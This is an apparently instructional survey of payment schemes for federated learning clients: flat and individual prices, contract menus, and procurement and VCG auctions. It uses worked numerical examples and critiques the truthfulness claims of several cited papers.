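The last column follows from the times. (The paper's introduction gives a saving of 69% for the digits, which does not match them.)

Training was fastest with individual prices on all three datasets, but differences in cost explain only part of the gain. The prices also reflected differences in the clients' data and in how much they valued the model. The time saving was largest in the digit test, which had the smallest budget and the clients who valued the model most on average.

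The clients' total surplus, including the value they placed on the model, was also higher with individual prices. In the digit test, it was about 78,000 units higher than with a flat price. The whole budget was 40 units, and joining every round cost each client 20 units on average, so nearly all of this gain comes from the values that the researchers assigned to a better model.

The researchers also drew the costs at random instead of measuring them, and calculated how often each client would join at a given price. The Raspberry Pis then joined at those calculated rates. The test is good evidence that better-balanced participation speeds up training, but it does not show that real owners would respond to prices as the formula predicts.

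### What the server has to know

Luo and colleagues assume that the server knows every client's cost and how much each client values the model. If the server had to ask, clients would gain by exaggerating their costs. In the 100-client example, an honest A client earns a surplus of 0.32 cents a round. If it claimed to be a D client, it would be paid 4.53 cents each time it joined, and by joining every round it would earn a surplus of 3.53 cents a round. The server might notice that a supposedly expensive client never misses a round. But even if the A client joined only as often as a real D client, its surplus would average 1.20 cents a round, nearly four times what it earns honestly. *Optimal Mechanism Design for Heterogeneous Client Sampling in Federated Learning* (Liao, Luo and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem of clients misreporting their private information.

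Rough estimates of clients' costs may be good enough for setting individual prices. In *The Price of Ignorance*, Han, Feng and colleagues (2026) simulated a related problem, in which a mobile operator pays users not to withdraw their data from a trained model. The best single price produced a total benefit to the operator and users of about 1,520 units, compared with about 1,976 for individual prices based on full knowledge. They then added random errors to the operator's estimates of what users wanted. Even when the typical error was five times the true value, individual prices lost only about 8% of their benefit.

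A server can also base prices on something it can observe, such as a client's connection type. Suppose it pays 2 cents to clients on Wi-Fi and 8 cents to clients on mobile data. All 100 clients in the example join, and the server pays 500 cents in total instead of 800. But owners can change what the server observes. A B client makes no profit on Wi-Fi at 2 cents. If its owner switches to mobile data and pays the same price for it as C's owner, a round costs 4 cents and the client makes a profit of 4 cents. The server then pays more, and the client uses mobile data it doesn't need.

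Han and colleagues' own proposal needs no information about individual users. The operator offers everyone the same price and raises it in steps, buying at each step from those willing to sell. When the operator wanted more data than users offered, this did about as well as setting individual prices with full information about each user. But it achieved only 61% of the benefit when users offered more than the operator wanted, because the operator could not pick the best sellers.

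In the 100-client example, raising the price from 1 to 2, 4 and then 8 cents would recruit everyone for exactly 375 cents if each client accepted the first price that covered its cost. Han and colleagues' simulated users did not hold out for a higher price, but if a server repeated the same price increases in every training round, owners would soon learn to wait for 8 cents.

### When a flat payment is enough

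If clients have similar costs, setting a separate price for each one helps little. Sarikaya and Ercetin prove that the server should offer all devices the same price when they need the same amount of computation and so have the same costs. If all 100 clients had costs between 3 and 4 cents, a flat payment of 4 cents would recruit everyone and overpay by at most 100 cents a round in total.

A flat payment also makes sense when the project is small. Paying all 100 clients in the example 8 cents exceeds their true costs by $4.25 a round. Over 100 rounds the excess is $425, probably less than the cost of designing and running a more complicated scheme. Over 3,000 rounds, the number Google needed for one next-word model, it is $12,750.

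Checking what each client's participation costs can take more money than it saves, even in a long project. If each check cost 5 cents per client per round, the server would spend 500 cents to avoid overpaying by 425. A single check that stays valid for months is much easier to justify.

### Choosing a scheme

Where a flat payment would be too wasteful, the choice of mechanism depends mainly on what the server knows about clients' costs. *Optimization Design for Federated Learning in Heterogeneous 6G Networks* (2023) describes how Ding and colleagues worked out the server's best offers when that knowledge is complete, partial or very limited. If the server knows how costs are distributed but not which client has which cost, it can publish a contract menu, a list of work-and-reward pairs from which each client picks one. If it doesn't know the distribution either, it can hold a procurement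 auction, in which clients bid the price at which they will work.

| What the server knows | Suitable scheme | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs are similar, or overpaying is cheaper than finding out | Flat payment | Identical sensors on mains power | Expensive clients drop out if costs diverge |
| Each client's cost, at least roughly | Individual prices | Phones of known models, all charging and on Wi-Fi | Clients change or misreport the facts that set their price |
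| The distribution of costs, but not each client's own | Contract menu | A trial shows that a quarter of clients are like D, but not which ones | The menu fits badly if the distribution is wrong |
| Little or nothing about costs | Procurement auction | A new project whose owners have very different data plans and battery habits | Too few competing bidders, especially for rare data |

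## Offering a menu of contracts

Each item on a contract menu pairs an amount of work with a reward. If the server sets the rewards correctly, each client does best by choosing the item meant for its type, so clients sort themselves by type. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya describe contracts as the most common approach in federated learning with a central server, whose position is like an employer's.

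### Designing the menu

1. Define the types by grouping clients with similar costs. The four invented devices, at 1, 2, 4 and 8 cents a round, are four types.
2. Estimate how many clients belong to each type.
3. Choose how much work each type should do. A cheaper type must do at least as much as a costlier one.
4. Calculate the rewards, starting with the costliest type and working down to the cheapest.
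5. Check that no type would earn more from another type's item or lose money on its own.

Dividing clients into more types makes a menu more precise. In simulations in *Carpe Diem* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), the server's benefit rose with the number of items because the rewards fitted the clients more closely. But with more items, a client's choice reveals more about its device, and the best menu takes longer to compute.

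For the second step, Nguyen and colleagues suggest market research or surveys, while Kang and colleagues rely on earlier observations of clients. A small trial with real payments is safer than a questionnaire, because Hastings and colleagues got inflated answers from theirs.

Errors in the frequencies change the server's total bill, but each client still picks the right item. Errors in the costs are more serious because they can keep clients from joining. If a round actually costs D's owner 9 cents, an item that pays 8 cents will recruit no D clients.

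### The reward rule

Number the types from 1, the cheapest, to K, the costliest. Type k has a cost of θₖ per round, does sₖ rounds and receives a total reward of rₖ. The rewards must satisfy two conditions:

- Participation: rₖ − θₖsₖ ≥ 0
- Truthfulness: rₖ − θₖsₖ ≥ rⱼ − θₖsⱼ for every other item j

The server starts with the costliest type and pays it exactly its cost, θ_K × s_K. The next type down could take the same item and do the same rounds more cheaply, which would leave it a surplus of (θ_K − θ_K₋₁) × s_K. The server therefore has to give it that much surplus on its own item too. The type below that could imitate this second type, so it needs the second type's surplus plus its own saving on the second type's rounds. Continuing down to the cheapest type gives the rule:

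rₖ = θₖsₖ + sum over all costlier types j of (θⱼ − θⱼ₋₁) × sⱼ

The first term is the client's cost and the sum is its information rent. *Incentive Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Multi-Dimensional Private Information* (Ding, Fang and Huang, 2020) proves that these rewards are the best for the server once it has chosen the amounts of work.

Suppose the server wants four rounds from A, three from B, two from C and one from D.

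| Device | Rounds | Calculation | Reward (cents) | True cost | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 8 × 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 4 × 2 + (8 − 4) × 1 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 × 3 + (4 − 2) × 2 + (8 − 4) × 1 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| A | 4 | 1 × 4 + (2 − 1) × 3 + (4 − 2) × 2 + (8 − 4) × 1 | 15 | 4 | 11 |
| Total | 10 | | 49 | 26 | 23 |

If the server knew each device's cost, it could buy the same ten rounds for 26 cents. At a flat 8 cents a round, those rounds would cost 80 cents, and the server would also have to limit the number of rounds, because A, B and C would otherwise do more.

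The next table checks every possible choice. Each number is the surplus in cents that a device would get from an item.

| Device | 4 rounds for 15 | 3 rounds for 14 | 2 rounds for 12 | 1 round for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| C | −1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| D | −17 | −10 | −4 | 0 |

No device gains by choosing another device's item, but A, B and C would each do equally well with the next item on the menu. The server can break these ties by adding 0.1 cents to C's reward, 0.2 to B's and 0.3 to A's. D only breaks even, so it may also need a small extra payment to join.

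The menu amounts to a falling price. The first round pays 8 cents, the second 4, the third 2 and the fourth 1, and each device stops when the next round would pay less than the round costs to run. The falling price gives owners a reason to register one phone several times. If A's owner opened four accounts and did one round with each, the server would pay 32 cents instead of 15, so the server needs some way to limit each device to one menu item.

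### What it costs to include D

Without D, C is the most expensive type, and its reward falls to its cost of 8 cents. B then gets 10 cents and A gets 11, for a total of 29. D's single round therefore adds 20 cents to the total. D receives 8 cents, and A, B and C each receive 4 cents more to keep them from choosing D's item.

The same calculation works for any type. An extra round from a client of type k costs the server:

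θₖ + (θₖ − θₖ₋₁) × (number of cheaper clients) / (number of clients of type k)

This comes to 1 cent for A, 3 for B, 8 for C and 20 for D. In the third step, the server should add rounds for a type as long as each added round is worth more to the server than that type's amount, provided that no type ends up with less work than a more expensive one.

The figure depends heavily on how common each type is. If only 10 of 100 clients are like D, the other 90 still need their extra rent, and each D round costs 8 + 4 × 90/10 = 44 cents.

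A menu can therefore exclude clients whose work is worth more than it costs. If D's round is worth 15 cents to the server, hiring D would create a net benefit of 7 cents, but the server saves 5 cents by leaving D out.

The server also can't use a menu to get more work from D than from C, even if D has rare and valuable data. Suppose it wants one round from C and two from D. A second round costs C 4 cents and D 8 cents, so C will pick its own item only if D's reward is at most 4 cents higher, while D will pick its own only if its reward is at least 8 cents higher. No pair of rewards can satisfy both conditions. A server that needs extra work from D has to find an observable trait that correlates with the rare data, such as the phone's language setting, and offer phones with that trait a separate menu.

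### Paying for processor speed

In Kang and colleagues' scheme, each contract pairs a processor frequency with a reward. A client's type is the quality of its data. Clients with accurate and reliable data need fewer passes of local training to reach a given accuracy and so use less energy, which is why good data have the same effect in the formulas as a low cost. The server pays the lowest type its energy cost. Each higher type gets the reward of the type below it plus its own energy cost for the additional speed.

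The simulation had 100 clients of ten equally common types, training on handwritten digits. Results were plotted for four of the types, and each did best with the item designed for it. The server also made more profit than with Stackelberg pricing, partly because clients kept less surplus. The simulated clients always chose the item most profitable to them, so the test confirms the algebra but doesn't show how phone owners would choose.

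Kang and colleagues assume that every device has the same bandwidth, transmit power and signal quality. This removes much of the difference between B on Wi-Fi and D on a slow mobile connection. Using data quality as the type is also difficult. Owners may know what they pay for mobile data, but they can hardly know how many passes their photographs need compared with other people's.

One line of the simplified optimisation problem also needs correcting before the scheme is implemented. It gives the participation condition as an equality for every type, but only the lowest type's condition should be an equality, as it is in the paper's reward formula. Equality for every type would leave every client with no surplus from its own item. The rewards for the four devices would be 4, 6, 8 and 8 cents, and A's owner would then take D's item and gain 7 cents.

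### Including upload time

Clients in the model of Ding and colleagues differ in their cost of using one training example and in the time they need to upload an update, and the server can observe neither. The server announces a deadline for each round and a menu that pairs amounts of data with rewards. A client that misses the deadline gets nothing. Upload time doesn't matter among clients that can meet the deadline, so the server can set their rewards by cost alone, using the rule above.

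A later deadline admits more clients but leaves time for fewer rounds. Ding and colleagues combine the two characteristics by calculating what it would cost the server to hire only one type, where "cost" means a weighted sum of the model's error and the money paid:

γ₁t/T + 1.89 × γ₂^(1/3) × γ₁^(2/3) × θ^(1/3)

Here t is the type's upload time, θ is its cost per example, and T is the total training time. γ₁ and γ₂ are the weights the server gives to error and money. Because the server buys fewer examples when they are expensive, the second part grows only with the cube root of θ, so an eightfold increase in θ doubles it.

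The simulation settings give upload time and the cube root of cost almost exactly equal weight, so adding the two reproduces the ranking of the five types.

| Simulated type | Cube root of cost | Upload time | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 1.3 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 7.5 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 8.5 | 14.1 |

Type 2 is the cheapest and type 3 the fastest, but type 1 has the best combination.

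If the server knows every client's type, its best contract hires only type 1. This follows from the assumption that all clients have statistically identical data. Their examples are then equally useful, so the server has no reason to buy any from a worse type.

The result is the same if the server knows how many clients of each type there are but not which is which. The server offers a single contract that just covers type 1's cost and sets the deadline at type 1's upload time. Clients with higher costs refuse, and the only cheaper type is too slow to meet the deadline. Any type that was both cheaper and at least as fast would rank above type 1. Only type 1 accepts, so the server pays no information rent.

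The server's problem is harder if it knows only the probability that a client belongs to each type. With ten clients and a 20% chance of each type, there is an 11% chance that none is of type 1, in which case the server would get no data. Ding and colleagues propose a "two-part uniform" contract, which offers the same item to a chosen group of types and nothing to the others. The payment has to cover the highest cost in the group, and the server has to wait for the group's slowest member.

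As a result, the best group doesn't always consist of the highest-ranked types. With three clients, the server chose types 1, 2, 4 and 5 and left out type 3, which is fast but would have raised the reward for everyone. As the number of clients grows, the risk that none of them is of the best type disappears, and the server again selects only that type.

In the simulations, the contracts cut the server's cost by up to 73.72% compared with one uniform item for all clients. The saving is this large because the chosen types differ widely. A uniform item has to cover the highest cost, 7.1, and the longest upload, 8.5, for a total of 15.6. Type 1's total is 4.1, or 74% less. More similar types would give a smaller saving.

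Ding and colleagues also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 500 clients. The saving over the uniform contract was up to 45.69% when clients made ten training steps per round and up to 37.37% when they made fifty. *Optimization Design for Federated Learning in Heterogeneous 6G Networks* reports a harder comparison on the same photographs, against three schemes designed for clients with non-identical data, where the largest savings were between 33.62% and 37.01%.

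Hiring only one type of client would be risky when different types hold different data. The deadline would exclude every phone on a slow connection, and the formula assigns no value to what the model could learn only from those phones.

### When clients differ in several costs

The menu for A to D needs only one cost per device because every round uses the same amounts of computing and data transfer. If the ratio of computing to data transfer varies, clients may have no fixed order from cheapest to costliest.

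Two more invented phones have different costs. The first is charging but uses mobile data, so each pass through its examples costs 1 cent and each exchange of the model with the server costs 4 cents. The second is on Wi-Fi with a low battery, so a pass costs 3 cents and an exchange costs nothing.

| Work | Charging, mobile data | Low battery, Wi-Fi |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pass, 1 exchange | 5 cents | 3 cents |
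| 4 passes, 1 exchange | 8 cents | 12 cents |

The reward rule compares each type with the next costlier one. If the order of types by cost depends on the job, any type might gain by imitating any other, so the server has to compare every pair. In *Incentivizing Differentially Private Federated Learning*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2021) count the conditions for clients whose computing, communication and privacy costs are hidden from the server. If each cost has four possible levels, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 types, with 64 participation conditions and 64 × 63 = 4,032 truthfulness conditions.

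A computer can handle that many conditions. If the amounts of work are fixed, finding the cheapest rewards is a linear programme, a standard problem that ordinary software solves quickly. Finding the best amounts of work at the same time is much harder, and so is estimating how common each of the 64 types is.

Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by letting items differ only in the number of examples a client uses. They can then rank all 64 types by the total cost of one more example, which leaves one participation condition and 63 comparisons between neighbouring types.

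This ranking relies on two simplifications. The first is that a client uploads at a fixed power for whatever time remains in the round. Using more examples then leaves less time for the upload, which saves communication energy. It would not save C's owner any mobile data, because the update stays the same size.

They also give every client the same fixed cost, the part that does not depend on the number of examples. Suppose, for example, that the server wants four passes from the charging phone and one from the low-battery phone, with one exchange each. If the server ranks the phones by cost per pass, it pays the low-battery phone 3 cents and the charging phone 4 × 1 + (3 − 1) × 1 = 6 cents under the rule. But the charging phone's real cost is 8 cents, including the exchange, so its owner would refuse.

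Recent work models computing and communication costs separately, but it is still difficult to design a menu when both costs vary between clients and are known only to them. Tan, Tang and Yu (2025), in *A Renegotiable contract-theoretic incentive mechanism for Federated learning*, calculate the two energy costs separately and give each client its own transmission rate. However, they assume that the communication cost is the same for every client in order to solve for the menu, which the server can renegotiate during training. *DaringFed* (2025) sets prices instead of offering a menu. Its cost function falls with both the client's computing ability and the communication resources available, and a client joins if its computing resources exceed a threshold.

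Sometimes a second private characteristic makes no difference to the menu. In *Matching-with-Contracts for the AI-RAN Market* (2026), which concerns AI services from mobile network operators rather than federated learning, users have two private characteristics, but only one affects which contract they prefer, so the menu needs to vary only with that one.

A menu can separate clients only by characteristics that affect which contract they prefer, and some characteristics that matter to the server don't affect that choice. In *Contract Design for Adaptive Federated Learning*, Yang, Cui and Cheung consider clients that differ in their computing cost and in how much each local training step improves the model. The server does best by hiring only the type with the highest ratio of contribution to cost and paying it exactly its cost. But clients with the same cost and less useful data would also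 break even on that contract, so they have no reason to refuse it. If the server raised the reward slightly to attract the best clients, it would attract these as well.

The simplest solution is to fix the number of exchanges and sort the clients into a few types. Four types require only 12 truthfulness conditions, so the server can try many combinations of work levels and calculate the cheapest rewards for each.

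### Paying for results

The menus described so far assume that clients do the work they sign up for. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2021) address clients who might sign up and then make little effort in *A Contract Theory based Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning*. Each item on the menu consists of a registration fee and a reward, and the client receives the reward only if its trained model passes an accuracy test on the server. The chance of passing is θ × e, where θ is the quality of the client's data and e is its effort, from 0 to 1. Effort costs the client c × e²/2, so if the reward is R, the client's best choice is e = θR/c.

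The server does best by setting the reward at the full value of a passing model, which gives the client the whole benefit of any additional effort. The server gets its share through the fee. If θ is 0.8 and R and c are both 100 cents, the client chooses an effort of 0.8 and passes with a probability of 64%. Its expected reward is 64 cents and its effort costs 32 cents, so it will pay a fee of up to 32 cents.

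At that fee, the client breaks even on average, but in 36% of cases it fails the test and loses 64 cents, including the cost of its effort. Many phone owners would probably refuse such a gamble.

Clients can also fail because their data are unusual. In experiments by Tian and colleagues, a model that reached 93% accuracy on a client's own data scored only 46% on the server's test. They set the pass marks between 23% and 41% to allow for this, but marks that low also make it easier for clients to pass with little effort.

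### Contracts that depend on timing

In asynchronous training, the server doesn't wait for slow clients. At regular intervals, it combines the updates that have arrived, giving older ones less weight. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) designed a menu of contracts for this kind of training in *Asynchronous Federated Learning with Incentive Mechanism Based on Contract Theory*. They sort clients into ten levels of data quality. Each contract sets a reward and an amount of effort, defined as the number of examples multiplied by the number of training passes over them, so a client with fewer examples makes more passes to fulfil the same contract.

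They tested the menu with 100 simulated clients learning to recognize handwritten digits. The system reached 80% accuracy in 8 seconds of computing time, while federated averaging took 53. Its final accuracy was 90.55%, about 3 percentage points higher than federated averaging. The same asynchronous system reached 89.3% without the menu, so more than half of the accuracy gain came from other parts of the design. They calculated the menu by assuming that all clients had the same processor speed and bandwidth, although asynchronous training is most useful when these differ.

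The scheme of Nguyen and colleagues pays clients more for joining early, because there is evidence that poor data or low participation early in training can permanently harm a model. Each contract specifies an effort, a joining time and a reward made up of a base payment and a bonus. During the critical early period, the bonus per unit of effort is 1 + ϑ/ln(2t) times its normal level, where t is the round and ϑ sets the size of the increase. The increase in round 10 is less than a quarter of that in round 1.

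A single index of capability determines a client's type, so the scheme does not treat computing and communication separately. Clients of the lowest type just break even, while more capable clients join at least as early, do more work and earn more. In simulations where the server knew only how common each type was, its benefit was up to 7.2% higher than with a menu that ignored timing, and it paid about 20% less in rewards.

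Nguyen and colleagues also ran real training with ten clients on one computer. Their system reached its target accuracy in about 20 rounds, compared with 61 for ordinary federated learning. The clients had equal computing power and differed only in their data. The researchers assumed that the clients with the most data and the most varied data would join early to get the bonus. The test therefore supports the value of getting good data early, but not the prediction that the bonus would lead these clients to join early.

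The scheme could work badly if the least capable devices have data that no other client has. Because the scheme lets these devices join later than the others, a phone like D might contribute its dialect only after the critical period, when the model may no longer learn it as well.

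## Buying participation by auction

A contract menu works well only if the server can estimate clients' costs accurately. A procurement auction doesn't need those estimates because clients bid their own prices, but its rules must give clients a reason to bid their true costs.

1. The server announces the task, the number of clients it wants and the rule it will use to score bids.
2. Each client sends a sealed bid, which the other clients cannot see. The bid contains a price and often other details, such as an upload time or an amount of data.
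3. The server chooses the winners by the announced rule.
4. It calculates a payment for each winner.
5. The winners train the model.
6. The server pays the winners that delivered what they promised.

A server can hold one auction for a whole project or one for every round. If it holds one every few minutes, software on the phone has to do the bidding.

### Critical payments

Suppose a round costs device A 1 cent, B 2 cents, C 4 cents and D 8 cents. The server needs one update from each of two devices and takes the two lowest bids. If it paid winners their own bids, A and B would make no profit by bidding their true costs. They would exaggerate and, as with self-reported costs, a cheap device that bid too high could lose the work to a costlier one. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Agents for Auction-based Federated Learning*, also warn that paying winners their own bids can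 lead to inefficiency and overpayment.

A winning client's critical payment is the highest bid with which it would still have won. If everyone bids honestly, A and B win, and either could have bid up to C's 4 cents without losing. The server therefore pays each 4 cents, which leaves A a surplus of 3 cents and B a surplus of 2.

A cannot gain by lying, because its bid affects whether it wins but not how much it receives. It is paid 4 cents if it bids anything below 4 cents, and it loses the work if it bids more. C could win by bidding 1.5 cents, but its critical payment would then be B's bid of 2 cents, which is less than the 4 cents the round costs it.

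*Toward an Automated Auction Framework for Wireless Federated Learning Services Market* (Jiao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) sets out two conditions that make truthful bidding a client's best strategy. The server must pay critical payments, and a client that wins with one bid must also win with any lower bid. Some sensible-looking selection rules break the second condition. For example, if the server rejected the lowest bid as suspiciously low, A could win only by raising its bid above B's.

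The server pays 8 cents in total for work that costs 3. It might pay almost as much if winners received their own bids, because A and B would try to ask for nearly 4 cents each. The main advantages of critical payments are that the server reliably finds the cheapest devices and that owners do not have to study their competitors.

### Scoring speed as well as price

A server that takes the lowest bids may end up with cheap but slow clients. It can instead rank clients by the value of their updates minus their bids. Suppose the server values the updates from A, B, C and D at 10, 9, 9 and 6 cents because their upload speeds differ.

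| Device | Value (cents) | Bid | Value minus bid | Result | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 9 | Wins | 5 |
| B | 9 | 2 | 7 | Wins | 4 |
| C | 9 | 4 | 5 | Loses | 0 |
| D | 6 | 8 | −2 | Loses | 0 |

A and B each need a score of at least 5 to stay level with C. A could have bid up to 10 − 5 = 5 cents and B up to 9 − 5 = 4 cents, so those amounts are their critical payments. A receives a cent more than B because its update is worth a cent more.

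This works only if the server can verify the values. If C's owner falsely claimed that C's update was worth 12 cents and the server couldn't check, C's score would rise to 8 and C would replace B. C would be paid 12 − 7 = 5 cents, a profit of 1 cent, and the server would be using a device that costs 4 cents instead of one that costs 2. Upload speed is fairly safe to score because the server can record when an update arrives and refuse to pay for a late one. The amount and quality of data are much harder to verify because the data never leave the device.

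*FMore* (2020) describes an auction that scores several resources at once. The server announces a scoring function, each device offers a combination of resources at a price, and the K devices with the highest scores win. The auction is meant to be simple enough for small edge devices. In simulations and real-world experiments, it reduced the number of training rounds and improved the model's accuracy.

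### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule

Sometimes the server cannot simply take the highest scores, because winners compete for a shared resource such as radio channels. It then has to look for the best combination of clients. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, or VCG, is the standard way to set payments in such cases. The server chooses the set of winners with the greatest net benefit, meaning the total value of their updates minus their bids. It then pays each winner:

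payment = own bid + greatest net benefit with this client − greatest net benefit without it

In the speed example, the greatest net benefit is 9 + 7 = 16 cents. Without A, the server would hire B and C for a net benefit of 12, so A receives 1 + 16 − 12 = 5 cents. Without B, it would hire A and C for a net benefit of 14, so B receives 2 + 16 − 14 = 4 cents. These equal the critical payments.

Under VCG, a client's surplus equals the whole group's net benefit, calculated with the client's true cost, minus an amount the client cannot influence. Each client therefore wants the server to find the best set of clients, and an honest bid helps the server do so.

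The argument fails if the server does not find the best set. For many selection problems, no known method finds the best answer quickly in every large case, so servers use shortcuts. A common one is the greedy method, which repeatedly takes the client that looks best among those remaining until there is no more room. In an invented example, a radio cell has four free channels.

| Phone | Channels needed | Value (cents) | Cost | Net benefit | Net benefit per channel |
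|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 2.33 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The greedy method takes the first phone, which has the highest net benefit per channel. Neither of the others then fits, so the total net benefit is 7 cents. Choosing the second and third phones instead would have given the best total, 8 cents. If the server puts its greedy results into the VCG formula, the first phone receives 3 + 7 − 8 = 2 cents for work that costs it 3 cents. Its owner would do better to exaggerate the cost and lose the auction.

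Critical payments still work with the greedy method. The first phone is selected as long as its net benefit per channel is at least 2 cents, which allows a bid of up to 10 − 3 × 2 = 4 cents. The server pays it 4 cents, and its owner has no reason to lie. The greedy method does, however, give the server 1 cent less net benefit than the best selection would.

### Bids for bandwidth and antennas

*An Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning in Wireless Cellular network* (Le, Tran and colleagues, 2020) applies this greedy method to phones that train a model through one base station. Each phone can submit several bids, of which the station can accept at most one. Each bid specifies the number of radio sub-channels and antennas requested, the local accuracy the phone will provide, and the energy cost to be compensated.

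To prepare a bid, a phone searches for the cheapest way to meet the station's deadline. It first fixes a level of local accuracy and finds the processor speed and transmit power that use the least energy. It then fixes that speed and power and finds the best level of accuracy. It repeats both steps until the cost stops falling. The procedure always converges, but not necessarily to the cheapest solution.

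The station divides each bid's net benefit by a weighted sum of the sub-channels and antennas requested. It accepts bids from the highest ratio down until the next one doesn't fit, and pays each winner its critical payment. Le and colleagues prove that honest phones never lose money, that the calculation is fast, and that the total benefit cannot fall below a certain share of the best possible. If each phone submits one bid and the largest request takes a tenth of the station's capacity, that share is at least 47%.

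They also conclude that the auction is truthful, but the proof treats each bid as coming from a separate bidder. A phone with several bids can sometimes gain by lying, because the station first keeps only each phone's bid with the highest net benefit. Suppose a phone offers one bid with a net benefit of 10 cents for ten units of capacity, and another with 6 cents for two units. The station keeps the first, which offers 1 cent per unit and loses to a rival that offers 2 cents. If the phone exaggerates the first bid's cost by 5 cents, the station instead keeps the second bid, which wins at 3 cents per unit and earns the phone a surplus of 2 cents.

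Anyone who implements the scheme should also correct the formula for the value of an update. In the paper, "local accuracy" measures remaining error, so lower is better, but the formula gives a higher value to a larger number.

In simulations with 10 to 50 phones, the auction produced a total benefit 400% higher than a scheme with fixed prices for sub-channels and antennas. The fixed-price scheme served phones in order of arrival until capacity ran out. It used more of the station's capacity and admitted more phones, but many of them contributed little. A fixed-price scheme that chose the best phones first would have been a harder test. Le and colleagues also calculated the exact optimum for up to 50 phones, so a server with that few bidders could probably use VCG.

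### Choosing by the mix of data

Jiao and colleagues designed an auction for clients that differ in how much data they hold and how typical those data are. They measure a client's distance from the population by summing the absolute differences between the client's share of each category and the population's share. If all ten digits are equally common in the population, a client that holds only five of them, in equal numbers, has a distance of 5 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1. Each client reports this distance along with its price, its amount of data and the radio channels it needs. Two clients that need the same channel cannot both win.

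1. The server sorts the clients into ten groups by distance and treats every client in a group as having the group's middle value.
2. It takes the groups in random order.
3. Within a group, it repeatedly picks the client that adds the most net benefit, after dividing by the number of clients whose channels it would block. It stops when no remaining client adds anything.
4. For each winner, it runs the group's selection again without that client to find the highest bid with which the client would still have won.

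The fourth step produces critical payments. Jiao and colleagues prove that no client gains by misstating its cost and that no honest client loses money. They assume that clients do not exaggerate the quality of their data, and would treat exaggeration as an attack on the model. They also assume that every device has enough memory and processor speed for the job.

The researchers based the value of a group's data on accuracy tests with two clients and handwritten digits. Their formula lowers the expected accuracy as the clients' average distance rises, which undervalues clients whose data complement each other. A client with only the digits 0 to 4 and another with only 5 to 9 each have a distance of 1, and so does the pair on average, even though together they cover all ten digits evenly. The tests also set a maximum distance of 1.2. A client with three digits or fewer has a distance of at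 least 1.4, so the server would reject it before considering its price. Device D's dialect would count against it in the same way.

A second version replaces the hand-written selection rule with a neural network trained on 5,000 simulated auctions. By design, a client's score always falls when its bid rises, so critical payments still work. In 1,000 further simulated auctions, the network produced a higher total benefit than the hand-written rule but was less fair, because it was better at identifying the most valuable clients. A simpler auction based only on prices and channel conflicts was fairer than both but produced the lowest total benefit.

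### Buying rounds at particular times

A phone may be free only in the evening, or have enough battery for only a few rounds. In *A Truthful Procurement Auction for Incentivizing Heterogeneous Clients in Federated Learning*, Zhou, Pang and colleagues therefore let clients bid for parts of a project. In each bid, a client states its price, a level of local accuracy, a period when it is available, and the number of rounds it can complete in that period. The server needs a fixed number of clients in every round, and the auction is designed to fill these places at the lowest total cost.

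The server also has to decide how many rounds to hold, since more thorough local training reduces the number needed. For each possible number, it discards the bids that are too slow or not thorough enough, fills the places from the remaining bids, and calculates the total cost. It then chooses the cheapest plan.

To fill the places, it repeatedly accepts the bid with the lowest price per place still empty. Zhou and colleagues give an example with three rounds and one client needed in each:

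| Client | Price | Available in rounds | Rounds offered | Price per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | 1–2 | 1 | $2.00 |
| 2 | $6 | 2–3 | 2 | $3.00 |
| 3 | $5 | 1–3 | 2 | $2.50 |

Client 1 wins round 1 and receives $2.50, the price per round of the next-best bid. Client 3 then wins rounds 2 and 3. The next-best bid is now client 2's at $3 a round, so client 3 receives $6.

These payments are not always critical, although the paper says they are and concludes that the auction is truthful. Suppose two rounds have one place each. Two phones are available only for the first round, at costs of $1 and $5, and two others only for the second, at $1.50 and $6. If all four bid their true costs, the $1 phone wins first and receives the next-lowest price, $1.50. If it bids $4 instead, the $1.50 phone wins first and fills the second round. The only remaining rival for the first round is then the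 $5 phone, so the $1 phone still wins but receives $5. Overbidding raises its surplus from 50 cents to $4.

The server can correct this by rerunning the selection once for each winner with that winner left out, as Jiao and colleagues do, and paying the winner the highest bid with which it would still have won at any step. The correction must also account for the number of rounds, because a client's bid can change which plan is cheapest.

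The method for choosing winners is useful even if the payments need correcting. In simulations with 1,000 clients, five bids per client and 20 places per round, it reduced the total cost by 75% compared with first come, first served, and by 40% compared with an existing online auction. The reduction was only 10% compared with a simple rule that ranks bids by price per round offered, whether or not the server still needs those rounds. The calculation took less than a minute on a laptop for 9,000 clients with ten bids each.

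### Several servers, shared clients

Most of these auctions assume a single buyer. Tang and colleagues point out that several servers may be competing for the same clients. For example, hospitals might train one model for each of several research institutes. In a double auction, both buyers and sellers bid.

Wang and Yen propose a double auction, run by a neutral broker, for training data and processor speed. The auction takes place once, before training starts, and a client can work for several servers at the same time.

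1. The broker announces a set of prices.
2. Each server works out how much data and processor speed it would like from each client at those prices, and sends a bid for them.
3. Each client works out how much it would like to supply, and sends its own bid.
4. The broker raises the price of anything for which demand exceeds supply and lowers the price where supply exceeds demand.
5. The process repeats until the bids hardly change.

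At the end of the auction, the payment formulas reduce to price times quantity. Each server buys data until a little more would be worth less to it than the price, and each client sells until a little more work would cost it more than it would earn. The result maximises the total benefit to servers and clients, and nobody has to tell the broker how much they value a model or what energy costs them. If a client has no more data to sell and servers still want more, the price servers pay rises above the price the client receives, and the broker keeps the difference.

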